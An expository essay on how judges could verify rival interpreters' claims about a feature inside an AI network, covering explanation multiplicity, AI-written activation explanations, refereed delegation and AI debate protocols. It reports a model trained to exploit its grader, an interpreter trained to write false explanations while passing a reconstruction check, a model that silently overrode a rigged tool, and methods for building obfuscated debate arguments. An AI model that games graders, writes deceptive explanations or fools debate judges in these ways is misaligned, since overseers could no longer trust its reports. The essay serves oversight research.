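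More data may not help either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent investigate a model trained to exploit known flaws in the system that graded its answers. The agent did better with only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the crucial documents, than with all the data. When it had all the data, it mostly searched the later stages, where it predicted the cause would be. Agents given AI-written explanations of the model's activations could find the cause without any training data.

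### Whether a network has one correct explanation

The tests so far have assumed that one reading is right. In experiments, Méloux and colleagues found that even tiny networks had many incompatible explanations that passed every test. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, a function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to search exhaustively for explanations, which they did in two ways.

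They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour by themselves, and found 85 that did so perfectly. The neurons in each circuit could be consistently interpreted as logical operations such as AND and OR in about 536 ways on average, or more than 45,000 in all. They then took two candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where these might be implemented. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 different ways in total. These fits had to hold under interventions as well as match the outputs.

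The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit method and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm method. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions. In the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, 3,209 valid circuits were found.

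It is unclear how far this applies to a dispute about F. XOR has only four possible inputs (apart from the noise the researchers added), so two explanations that are right about all four have no other inputs on which to differ. A language model can receive a practically unlimited variety of messages, and "user is from B" and "machine-translated text" differ on many of them. Disputes about the exact circuit inside a large model seem more like the XOR case.

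*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) later found the same problem in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, but in a less worrying form. When the researchers varied the inputs and kept the task the same, their method returned circuits that had different parts but were functionally interchangeable. Two interpreters could therefore report different circuits and both be right about what the network does.

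*Explanation Multiplicity* is less reassuring. It examined what happens when someone files an explanation as evidence, and found that claims about circuits changed when analysts made different but defensible choices. It considered whether its circuits were interchangeable too, but the measurements indicated that they were not. The two papers varied different things, so both may be right. For an inspection, it would be prudent to fix the method of analysis before either side sees the results.

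*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative explanations were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. If this holds more widely, judges would do better to test a model on messages to which it responds confidently.

### How accurate AI-written explanations are

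The interpreters would probably present their readings in ordinary language, and researchers have begun to measure how far such text can be trusted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method uses two language models. One explains an activation in writing, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that explanation alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, on the theory that a good description contains enough to reconstruct what it describes.

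The explanations for Opus 4.6 often got the details wrong. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports Anthropic's finding that claims about the theme of a text were plausible 64% of the time, claims about a named person or thing 28%, and claims about details 24%. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, an explanation named a source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred across neighbouring words, and recommend reading the explanations for themes.

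These figures cover only claims about the input text, which anyone can check by reading the text. Nobody has comparable figures for claims about what a model intends, because there are no known correct answers to score them against.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* also tested whether accurate reconstruction guarantees a true explanation. Claude normally writes the example explanations that the method starts from. The experimenters told Claude to write false ones instead and trained a pair of models on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The pair rebuilt activations almost as well as a normal pair (explaining 68% of the variation, against 70%), but 99.3% of the claims it wrote were implausible. Only 7.6% of the normal pair's claims were plausible at the end of training, down from 21% at the start.

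The experimenters used one small model and a fifth of Anthropic's training documents, and Anthropic's own explanations were far more accurate. The result still matters for rival states, because a state could train its interpreter to write false explanations and then cite a good reconstruction score as proof of honesty.

The two readings in a debate may be equally fluent and differ in one claim, which would make judging them harder than spotting a description of the wrong text. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested both tasks on one trained pair, using the model that rebuilds activations as a stand-in for a human judge. The model ranked the right explanation above explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but above a copy with one claim changed only 60.2% of the time. The second test had just 35 cases and a standard error of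 6.7 points, so its result is compatible with guessing.

Denamganaï attributes the failure to the training, which never requires an explanation to rule anything out. His draft covers one pair of models and tests only claims that can be settled from the conversation alone, so it does not show how well the method would work on claims about a model's aims.

Interpreters' explanations may become more accurate. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) introduced a training method that led to far fewer invented patient names in explanations of activations from clinical summaries. But an accurate explanation can still reveal nothing about the network if the AI that wrote it worked out what the input was and commented only on that. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) investigated whether such explanations represent what the target model knows. Barez and colleagues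 report that recent studies found shortcuts of this kind to be severe and common. The judges should therefore treat an interpreter's explanation as a suggestion about what to test, and give it no weight as evidence until it has passed those tests.

### When both readings pass, or a reading cannot fail

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced a small version of the judges' problem when they gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculation tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The AI-written explanations referred to deception, which could mean that the model planned to mislead the user or that it had merely noticed the discrepancy. Both readings fitted the behaviour. The researchers preferred the second because a plan should be present before the model acts on it, and the references to deception appeared only at the answer itself.

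Judges can often look for a test whose result would depend on which reading is right. If neither interpreter can propose one, the judges should check whether the disagreement matters. Suppose one interpreter says that F represents a user's nationality and the other says that it represents the user's location. If switching F off closes the gap whichever reading is right, the answer to the states' question is the same. Méloux and colleagues describe this pragmatic position, that several explanations are acceptable as long as they serve the purpose at hand.

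It fails when the purpose is to choose between the readings. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that when incompatible explanations fit all the available evidence, only additional assumptions can decide between them. Méloux and colleagues found that a preference for simplicity could not single out one explanation in their experiments. An honest judge would have to report that the crux is undecided, and the verdict would then depend on the burden of proof the states had agreed on.

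The states can make this less likely by choosing modest claims. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), which includes audits of models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, compares how hard it is to prove different claims about a network. One example is enough to prove that some group of at most k components can produce a behaviour. Proving that no smaller group can do so means ruling out every smaller group. B should therefore claim that F causes some of the gap, which the judges can test directly, not that F is its only cause. This difficulty is most extreme for claims that nothing is hidden anywhere in a network.

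An interpreter could also protect its reading by making it vague. "F responds to something about how people write" would survive every result in the activation table. Denamganaï measures how informative a description is by

I = −log μ

where μ is the share of activations of which the description is true. "The model is processing text" is true of all of them and scores zero. The same measure could apply to features. If the vague reading of F fits 40% of the network's features, it carries about 1.3 bits of information (taking logarithms to base 2), while a reading that fits one feature in 10,000 carries about 13.3.

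The judges could avoid arguing about vagueness by requiring each interpreter to state, before the activation test, the probability that F will be active on each message. They would then compute each interpreter's Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, which averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if F was active, 0 if not). A lower score means better forecasts.

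Suppose B's interpreter gives 90% for every message from B and 10% for the rest, while A's gives 90% for every translated message and 10% for the rest. Using the figures in the activation table, B's interpreter scores 0.08 and A's scores 0.40. An interpreter whose reading is compatible with anything, and which therefore always gives 50%, scores 0.25. A vague reading thus scores better than a precise but wrong one, and worse than one that is precise and right.

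## How a large dispute is narrowed to one checkable step

The tests on F produced figures such as a 22-point gap in the quality of advice, which shrank to 2 points when the judges switched F off. Each figure comes from running a large network on 1,600 messages and involves far more arithmetic than a person could check. If the two interpreters report different gaps, the judges have to find out which one is wrong without redoing the whole calculation. Computer scientists have a good way to do this for pure calculation, but their methods for questions that also need human judgement depend on stronger conditions.

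### Searching a calculation by halves

*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) describes how a client can get the result of a program that is too demanding for the client's own computer. The client gives the program to several servers and, without trusting any of them, gets the right answer as long as at least one is honest. The 2013 journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation*, gives the method its name.

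Suppose that two servers run the same program on the same input and report different outputs. Their memories had the same contents at the start and have different contents at the end, so their calculations must have parted at some step. The referee, who may be the client, asks each server for a fingerprint of its memory halfway through. If the fingerprints match, the referee searches the second half of the program. If they differ, the referee searches the first half. For a program of 16 steps, the search might go like this:

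| Round | Compare memory after step | Fingerprints | Steps left to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | Match | 9 to 16 |
| 2 | 12 | Differ | 9 to 12 |
| 3 | 10 | Differ | 9 and 10 |
| 4 | 9 | Match | 10 |

The servers agree about the memory after step 9 and disagree about it after step 10. The referee carries out step 10 and sees which server got it wrong. An honest server can't lose, because every fingerprint it gives is correct.

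Each round halves the part of the computation still in dispute, so a program of n steps takes about log₂ n rounds. A network with 500 billion weights needs roughly 10¹⁵ operations to read a thousand words. Since log₂(10¹⁵) ≈ 49.8, the referee needs 50 rounds. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take only 87 rounds.

The referee can check the last step without a copy of the whole memory. Each server can compute its fingerprint as a Merkle tree, by fingerprinting every entry in memory, then fingerprinting those fingerprints in pairs, and continuing until one is left. To prove that an entry belongs to a memory of 100 billion entries, the server shows the referee about 37 fingerprints along the path from that entry to the top.

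Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, most of them at the company Gensyn AI, adapted the method to training and running neural networks. Each server saves fingerprints of the network at intervals during training. The referee finds the first interval on which two servers differ, and the servers repeat that part of the training with more frequent fingerprints until they reach a single training step. With 20 fingerprints at each level, the servers repeat

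1/20 + 1/20² + 1/20³ + … ≈ 5.3%

of the training. The referee then looks inside the disputed step for the first operator on which the servers differ, such as one multiplication of two matrices. Recomputing one operator takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. A single server could instead give a cryptographic proof that it ran the program correctly, but Arun and colleagues put the cost of such a proof at 10,000 times the cost of the program or more.

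In an inspection, this method could settle whether F was active on a given message, or whether the training data and code that state A declared produce the weights it committed to, but it could not settle what F means.

The protection also fails when both servers are dishonest, because the referee catches one and accepts the other's wrong output. Two rival states would seldom want the same false figure, but each might report a different one. Catching A's interpreter in an error would therefore not show that B's figure was right. The third group of computers in Cankaya's sealed facility would help, since it gives the judges another party that may be honest.

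### Rounding differences between chips

The search relies on honest servers getting exactly the same numbers, and on real chips they often don't. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum can change the result. In a common 32-bit format,

(1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 = 0

because the nearest number to 100,000,001 that the format can store is 100,000,000. But

1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) = 1

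Chips split long sums among thousands of small processors, and different chips split them differently, which can change how the results are rounded. Rival states might insist on different chips, since each would suspect the other's hardware. The search for the disputed step would then lead the referee to a harmless rounding difference and make an honest party look like a cheat.

Arun and colleagues deal with this by forcing every chip to add numbers in the same order. How much this slows a model depends heavily on the hardware. A language model with about a billion parameters took 58% longer to run on one fairly powerful chip, and more than three times as long on a weaker one. Their software handles only 32-bit numbers and a single chip on each side, whereas developers spread large models over many chips and often use less precise formats. Cankaya's draft, which requires the facility's computers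 to agree exactly, would raise the same engineering problem at a larger scale.

The other approach is to tolerate small differences. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) measured how far honest results differ across four types of chip and set a limit for each operator. The referee searches only for differences above the limit. A cheat could try to change the final output by adding a small error at every operator, each within the limit. No such attack succeeded against the measured limits. Limits derived from rounding theory were 100 to 1,000 times looser for language models, and up to 2.4% of attacks on one model got past them.

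The measured limits have a drawback for states. At the last step, a committee votes on whether the disputed operator is within its limit, and Yao and colleagues assume that most committee members are honest. If each state appoints one member and a neutral country appoints the third, the neutral member decides every contested vote. Yao and colleagues also designed the method for models with public weights, so the states would have to run it inside the sealed facility.

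Rounding hardly matters for most of the figures in the dispute over F. It could matter for a message where F is almost exactly at the cut-off for counting as active, but the judges could agree in advance to leave such messages out.

### What perfect debaters could settle

Searching by halves also works on a claim about a total. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are really 168. She has to say how many are below 500. If she gives the correct figure, 95, she is left with 74 in the upper half, where there are really 73. Bob points to the upper half, and Alice has to split it again. Each time she splits a range, she has to put the extra prime in one of the two parts. After ten rounds she is claiming that a single number, perhaps 873, is prime. Alice loses because the judge can divide that number by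 3.

The judge has only done some addition and subtraction and checked one number, although the original claim was about a thousand. This idea is behind the theorem that makes debate look so powerful. The class PSPACE contains every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Irving and colleagues prove that for every such problem there is a judge for whom perfect play leads to the right answer, with the same kind of limit on the judge's running time and the number of turns.

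The proof is short because a standard result in complexity theory lets one write any problem in PSPACE as a longer version of ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), with more arguments and replies before the quick check. So PSPACE includes working out who wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns. It also includes simulating a physical process for an enormous number of steps, though the version of debate that repeatedly splits the simulation in half works only if the process has no randomness.

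Perfect play is a very strong assumption, because the theorem keeps the judges' work small but doesn't limit the debaters' work. Suppose the interpreters dispute how many of the roughly 10⁴⁷ possible ten-word messages activate F. The judges could settle this with 157 halvings and one test of the network. But an honest interpreter would have to know the correct total, both overall and for every part its opponent pointed to. In general, it would have to run the network on all 10⁴⁷ messages.

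### Debaters with limited computing power

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) aims to limit the debaters' work too. In its protocols, an honest debater needs little more computing than doing the task once would take, and can still beat an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements needed is fixed, however long the task is.

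The simplest protocol uses cross-examination. Alice writes out her whole solution, Bob names one step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The task can be a set of instructions in ordinary language, such as a plan for the 1,600-message test of F. Suppose the plan runs every message once with F left alone and once with F switched off, and security experts judge whether each reply repairs the planted weakness. That would take 3,200 expert judgements. In a debate, B's interpreter would predict the experts' judgement of every reply and publish the full list. A's interpreter would pick the entry it considered most clearly wrong, and the experts would judge only that reply. B's interpreter would lose if that entry was wrong, even if correcting it would hardly change the gap.

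The result requires a written solution that a person with enough time could check in full. Without one, a dishonest debater may be able to produce an argument whose flaw an honest debater cannot find in any reasonable time. An interpreter that recognises a dangerous feature because it has seen a million others might have no such solution to show. The result also requires debaters that can predict human judgements very accurately.

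The third condition applies when human judgements vary. If experts disagree about a reply, the list can only give the probability that an expert will approve it. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example, one debater estimates that 75% of people would find a flaw in a study. If its opponent objects, the judges ask a sample of people, and the first debater wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75%.

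Small errors in these probabilities could add up over a long task. To control this, the authors use a number K, defined so that

change in the probability of the final answer < K × largest change in the probability of any one judgement

If a conclusion holds only when 100 near-certain judgements are all favourable, K is about 100, because a 1% chance of error in each judgement can overturn the conclusion more than half the time. K is much lower for a conclusion that depends on a large average, provided the average isn't close to the cut-off.

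The number of human judgements grows with K², so it is fixed only if K is. Even with K = 1, the published protocol's formula for the final check requires about 20 million judgements, and the side that is right is guaranteed only a 60% chance of winning. Repeating the debate about 130 times and taking the majority result would raise that to 99%. The proof is meant to show that the number of judgements need not grow with the task, and a more careful analysis might reduce it a great deal. For now, two governments could not use the theorem to estimate how many experts to hire.

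Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how much of a debate the judge has to read. They call this the debate query complexity and count it in bits, the ones and zeros of the record. They describe a task as a circuit, a network of simple logical operations called gates, each with two inputs. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob gives the number of one gate that he says is wrong. The judge reads that number, Alice's output for the gate and its two inputs, which for a circuit of s gates comes to at most

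log₂ s + 3 bits

For 10¹⁵ gates this is 53 bits, about as much as seven letters of text. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge has to read at least log₂ n bits, and letting the judge read at random hardly lowers this minimum. The paper also shows that for any problem debate can decide efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log n.

In this theorem the debaters again have unlimited computing power, and somebody has to write down the other 10¹⁵ values. A human judge would also read sentences about a network, and those sentences contain far more than 53 bits and are open to interpretation. But the result suggests that the judge's reading time need not be the main obstacle. Turning the dispute into steps that both sides accept is likely to be harder.

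The states could easily disagree about the plan itself, for example about what switching F off should mean. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 paper allows for this. One debater can propose a plan, justify each part and then carry it out, and the other can object to any step, including one in the justification. The dispute might then narrow to whether setting a feature to zero is a fair way of switching it off. Experts may well disagree about even this small question, and the theorem doesn't help if the people answering are systematically wrong.

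### Checking one interpreter without an opponent

An interpreter can sometimes prove a claim without an opponent. Suppose B's interpreter claims it can tell from the network's activations whether a message came from B. The judges toss a coin to decide whether to use a message from B or from elsewhere, then show the interpreter only the activations. If it were guessing, it would have about a one in a million chance of answering correctly 20 times in a row. The judges don't have to trust the interpreter, because it doesn't see the result of the toss.

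This is a simple interactive proof, in which a powerful prover convinces a weaker verifier by answering questions it could not reliably answer if its claim were false. In 2021 Anil and colleagues introduced prover-verifier games, which train neural networks for both roles. The verifier decides after one message from the prover. Kirchner and colleagues trained language models on the same game in 2024 and found that the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool.

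Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, found that in the 2021 design the verifier's best strategy may differ from the one that gives a reliable proof. They instead let the prover and verifier exchange many messages, which in theory extends the problems the pair can settle from NP to PSPACE, the same class as debate. Their verifier learns how to question the prover from examples with known answers. For an inspection, small networks with planted objectives could serve as examples, although the verifier might do worse on a real model.

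A second interpreter can be necessary when a calculation consults a human judge, even though one prover can settle the same class of problems as two debaters. The well-known single-prover proof for PSPACE turns a calculation into algebra, and nobody has an equation for what a human judge will say. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method works for every calculation that consults such a judge. Intuitively, if the result depends on every one of a million human answers being correct, a verifier without help has to check all million.

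Chen and colleagues found two cases in which a single prover is enough. In one, the answers follow a simple polynomial, a formula with enough structure that the verifier needs only one answer. Human judgement is unlikely to be so regular. In the other, more useful case, the calculation is ε-robust, meaning that its result stays the same when up to a share ε of the answers are wrong. The verifier then needs to check only a random sample, whose size is roughly proportional to 1/ε when no question depends on the answer to another.

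There are 800 messages from B and 800 from elsewhere, so each wrong grade changes the gap by 1/800, and it would take 176 wrong grades out of 1,600, or 11%, to remove the 22-point gap completely. If B's interpreter had invented the whole gap, a random sample of 40 grades would have a 99% chance of including at least one false grade, since 0.89⁴⁰ ≈ 0.01. The experts could therefore test for this by checking 40 replies, without A's interpreter.

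B's interpreter must commit to its grades before the judges draw the sample, or it could correct whichever grades they chose. When later questions depend on earlier answers, Chen and colleagues have the prover fix each layer of questions and answers with a checksum at the start. The whole calculation must also be fixed in advance. In debate, by contrast, the debaters can divide a claim into parts as they go, as Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*.

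Chen and colleagues argue that results which depend on human judgement should be robust anyway, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that a few mistakes could overturn isn't worth much. This is persuasive for averages like the gap, and the states could make other judgements more robust by asking several experts each time. But some important claims can't be made robust. For example, "No message makes the network attack" is false if a single message out of 10⁴⁷ does, and a random sample would almost certainly miss it.

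A second interpreter helps with this kind of claim because it can show the judges where to look. If B's interpreter can identify the message, the judges can settle the matter with one test, but otherwise it helps them very little.

A second interpreter can also reduce the work of comparing readings. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) studies a judge who has to choose the better of two models that predict a measurement that is hard to obtain. The two readings of F could be treated as such models, since each predicts which messages will activate F. The judge draws a sample of messages and asks both interpreters what each reading predicts and what F did. If their reports differ, the judge checks one of the differences and uses the report of whichever interpreter was right about it.

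The judge therefore makes only one measurement, however large the sample is. An earlier method with one prover needs a number of measurements proportional to 1/η, where η is the error the judge will accept, so about 100 for an error of 1%. Having two provers helps most when the two readings' predictions differ only on very rare messages, because a judge with one prover might then have to test nearly every possible message. However, the interpreters' work grows exponentially with the length of the input in the general case. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman show that this would be true even if the interpreters had the models' full code, assuming that certain well-known problems are as hard as most computer scientists believe.

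### What the guarantees promise

Theorems about debate usually make two promises. Suppose that Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. The first promise, completeness, covers true claims:

P(judge accepts | honest Alice, any Bob) ≥ c

The second, soundness, covers false ones:

P(judge accepts | any Alice, honest Bob) ≤ s

Here c is above one half and s is below it. "Any" includes opponents that lie, stall or have far more computing power. When every step has a definite answer, c = 1 and s = 0, so the honest side always wins. "Honest" means following the strategy the protocol prescribes, which includes finding the faulty step as well as telling the truth.

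Chen and colleagues object that debate may be unrealistic because it needs two equally able models, one of them truthful. The objection about ability is weaker against doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest side can be much less powerful than its opponent as long as it has enough computing power for the task itself. The objection about truthfulness is harder to answer, because each of the two promises depends on one debater being honest.

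The guarantees also differ in how much the honest side has to know about its opponent. In prover-estimator debate, an earlier protocol, the honest side has a winning reply to every dishonest strategy, but the reply may depend on that strategy in a complicated way. Li and colleagues designed a protocol in which the same honest strategy works against every opponent. This would be valuable to rival states, since neither can examine the other's interpreter beforehand and train its own to counter it.

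Even this stronger guarantee only means that the side that is right has a winning strategy, not that anyone will use it, and both states have reasons to train interpreters that won't. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman think that methods like theirs often keep working when both provers pursue their own interests. They point out that competing providers already use one refereed-delegation protocol commercially, and that it gives them a reason to be truthful. But those providers disagree about calculations that a referee can repeat exactly. Whether states would have a similar reason to be honest about a network's aims depends on what they stand to gain from the verdict, which these theorems don't cover.

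## False arguments that nobody can refute, and objectives that nobody can find

When Alice overstated the number of primes below 1,000, Bob could always point to the half of the range with the mistake in it, because he could count the primes himself. But an interpreter may detect that its opponent's conclusion is false without being able to locate the wrong step. Even an honest interpreter then has no specific error to show the judges.

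### How the problem arose in human debates

OpenAI researchers ran into this problem in 2019 when they staged debates over physics puzzles. They treated an argument as correct if the other debater could not point out a flaw in it. In one debate, Elizabeth Barnes argued both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. She believed that the distances had to be equal, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. This suggested that one pipe had higher pressure and so a longer jet. Barnes and her colleagues report that she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not point to the flaw.

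By December 2020 the researchers had rules against evasion and ambiguity, but a dishonest debater could still use what Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know its conclusion is false, but the argument has so many steps that neither can find the few faulty ones in reasonable time. Barnes and Christiano report that, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could make such an argument for every physics question they had been studying.

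Such arguments are easy to build. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim, C. It picks a statement P that is as likely to be true as false, and argues:

1. P is true.
2. If P is true, then C is true.

Exactly one of these steps is false. If P is false, the first step is false and the second is true, because in formal logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false. If P is true, the second step is false, because C is false. An opponent who doesn't know whether P is true can't tell which step to attack. The debater then defends each step in the same way with a new statement, which gives four steps, still with exactly one false. After ten rounds of splitting there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 steps, and each has about a 0.1% chance of being the false one. An opponent who challenges a step at random will almost certainly challenge a true one and lose.

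The debater looks for a statement that would probably be true if its answer were right, has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong, and sounds like something an honest debater would say. In the dispute over F, A's interpreter might claim that the network identifies a question's topic before it identifies anything about the user, and B's interpreter may not know whether this is true.

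Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that nobody has factored, although quick tests show that it isn't prime. The honest debater cites one of these tests and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably identify a false one for any X could factor the number.

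They don't think this example would fool a judge in practice. The honest debater could explain that checking the proof is far easier than factoring, so if nobody can find a mistake in the proof, there probably isn't one. They knew of no such explanation in the physics debates.

Judges can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones are long too. Barnes and Christiano published two honest arguments that each had around 30 statements with less than half of the argument written out. The debaters' probabilities for any final statement in these arguments differed by at most about four percentage points (roughly 100% against 96%), and a judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favor the honest side. A judge who spot-checks a step in an obfuscated argument will almost always find it correct, as they always would in an honest one.

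One reader suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether its opponent's argument was obfuscated. The reply was that the reasons for suspicion may be hard to defend. Someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that an approach will get messy but be unable to justify the feeling to a layperson. An interpreter that has learned from millions of features could have the same difficulty justifying its suspicions.

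The evidence comes from a few physics problems and the researchers' own attempts to find the flaws. They had not systematically shown the arguments to other experts. But the recipe doesn't depend on physics, and Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust only arguments short enough to search or robust enough to be right unless they contain many flaws. Doubly-efficient debate relies on the first kind, since it requires a complete written argument, and two later protocols rely on the second.

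### Putting probabilities on sub-claims

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer ask the second debater to find the faulty step. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each step is to be true. Alice, the prover, has to show that his estimates are wrong. A debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the main question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
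2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and divides the question into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. A trusted random draw picks one combination, using Bob's probabilities. A rule that both sides accepted at the start turns this combination into an answer to the main question. Alice gains if the answer differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
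5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the debate repeats from step 2 with that sub-claim as the question. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the random draw.

Suppose Alice obfuscates. She divides a false claim into ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the one, so each has a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks a sub-claim and says that 90% is too low. If the judge then rules on it, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, so on average she gets

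0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Alice does no better by saying "too high." Bob has defeated the argument without finding its flaw, because Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either. An honest Alice comes out ahead because she gets a small reward at the start if her answer agrees with Bob's first estimate, and an honest Bob's estimate will agree when her answer is right.

A dishonest Bob could try to doubt everything. Whether he can get away with it depends on how stable Alice's argument is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, at each division into sub-claims,

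chance of overturning the main claim ≤ ρ × largest chance of error in any one sub-claim

Suppose the main claim is true but Bob gives it only a 20% chance, and ρ is 4. To be consistent, his probabilities for the sub-claims must overturn the main claim 80% of the time, so he has to be wrong about at least one sub-claim by 20 percentage points or more. Alice knows the right answers, so she picks that one. If Bob keeps lying, the same thing happens in the next round, until he contradicts himself or a human judgement contradicts him. The stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round, so Alice's gain when she catches him outweighs her earlier losses.

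If a claim requires all 99 of its sub-claims to be true, ρ is 99, and Bob can doubt the claim by 80 points while doubting each sub-claim by only 0.8 points. Alice can hardly punish errors that small. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this, and under their rules Bob wins whenever neither side can find a flaw, so true but delicate arguments lose along with obfuscated ones. They argue that people should distrust an argument built on many uncertain judgements if a small error in any of them could overturn it.

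### Measuring sensitivity before choosing a sub-claim

Li and colleagues' protocol is simpler. Alice divides her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob can then either show that the claim is too sensitive to errors in the sub-claims, and win at once, or choose a sub-claim and continue the debate there. A human judge decides the last sub-claim.

To measure sensitivity, Bob gives every sub-claim a weight. He considers each set of sub-claims that would overturn the main claim if Alice were wrong about all of them, and the weights in every such set must add up to at least 1. The smallest total weight that achieves this is the claim's fractional block sensitivity:

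ρ = min (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q)

where t₁ to t_q are the weights of the q sub-claims. Bob then picks sub-claim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If the main claim is false, the sub-claims that Alice got wrong have a total weight of at least 1, so Bob picks one of them with a probability of at least 1/ρ. He doesn't need to know which they are. This ρ is the same quantity as in prover-estimator debate, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues show.

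Suppose B's interpreter plays Alice and claims that switching F off improves the advice to users from B on most of 99 programming tasks. It says this is true of 66 of them. If fewer than 50 of the tasks show the improvement, at least 17 of the 66 sub-claims must be false. Giving each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 satisfies the rule, and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9. Li and colleagues use the round figure of 4 for a two-thirds majority. Bob would therefore have about a one in four chance of picking a false sub-claim at random.

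The debate can go deeper. Switching F off improves the advice on a task if it does so for most of 99 messages, and it improves the reply to a message if most of 99 experts think so. That makes 99³ = 970,299 expert opinions in total. If B's interpreter claims a two-thirds majority at every level and the main claim is false, a single debate that ends with one expert's opinion exposes the falsehood with a probability of at least

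(1/4)³ = 1/64

Therefore, 64 runs would catch a false claim at least 63% of the time, and about 190 runs would catch it 95% of the time. Either takes far less work than consulting experts 970,299 times.

If an honest Alice knows the right answer to every sub-claim, as the theorem assumes, she never loses a run, so one loss is enough to refute her. But if B's interpreter is right about F and misjudges an expert's opinion in 1% of runs, it will lose at least one of 190 runs about 85% of the time. The states would then have to compare its loss rate with the 1.6% expected from a false claim, and reliably telling 1% from 1.6% takes roughly 4,000 runs.

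If B's interpreter instead claimed an improvement on only 50 of the 99 tasks, a single error would overturn the majority, so each of the 50 sub-claims would need a weight of 1 and ρ would be 50. If the states had set a limit of 4, B's interpreter would lose immediately.

Averages tend to do well by this measure. Removing the 22-point gap in the quality of advice would take 176 wrong grades out of 1,600, so a weight of 1/176 on each grade is enough, and ρ is at most about 9. Li and colleagues point out that the robustness Chen and colleagues require for a single prover is a special case of low sensitivity, in which all the answers have equal weight.

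### What the guarantees mean for a single dispute

The two protocols handle the same class of problems, and the number of debates needed grows with ρᵈ in both, where d is the depth. However, they provide different guarantees.

| | Prover-estimator debate | Sensitivity protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's task | Estimate how likely the sub-claims are | Measure ρ, then draw a sub-claim at random |
| Who picks the next sub-claim | Alice | Bob |
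| What the promise covers | Most questions of a given kind | Every question |
| Equilibrium | Stackelberg | Dominant strategy |
| True but sensitive claims | Bob wins | Bob wins |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed their protocol for training, where an AI system answers a great many questions and the aim is to get nearly all of them right. Their theorem says that, under certain conditions, Alice ends up answering more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, where ε is a small error that the designers choose. If ε is 1%, she answers more than 95% correctly. But two states with a single dispute about one network can't tell from this guarantee whether their dispute is among the exceptions, and a state with something to hide would try to make sure that it was.

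In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to a strategy first and the other chooses the best reply to it. Here Alice goes first, and Bob's strategy is a reply to her specific strategy. To train the two systems, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating Bob several times for every update to Alice. A company that owns both can do this easily, but State B would need long access to State A's interpreter, and A could switch to another version on the day of the debate.

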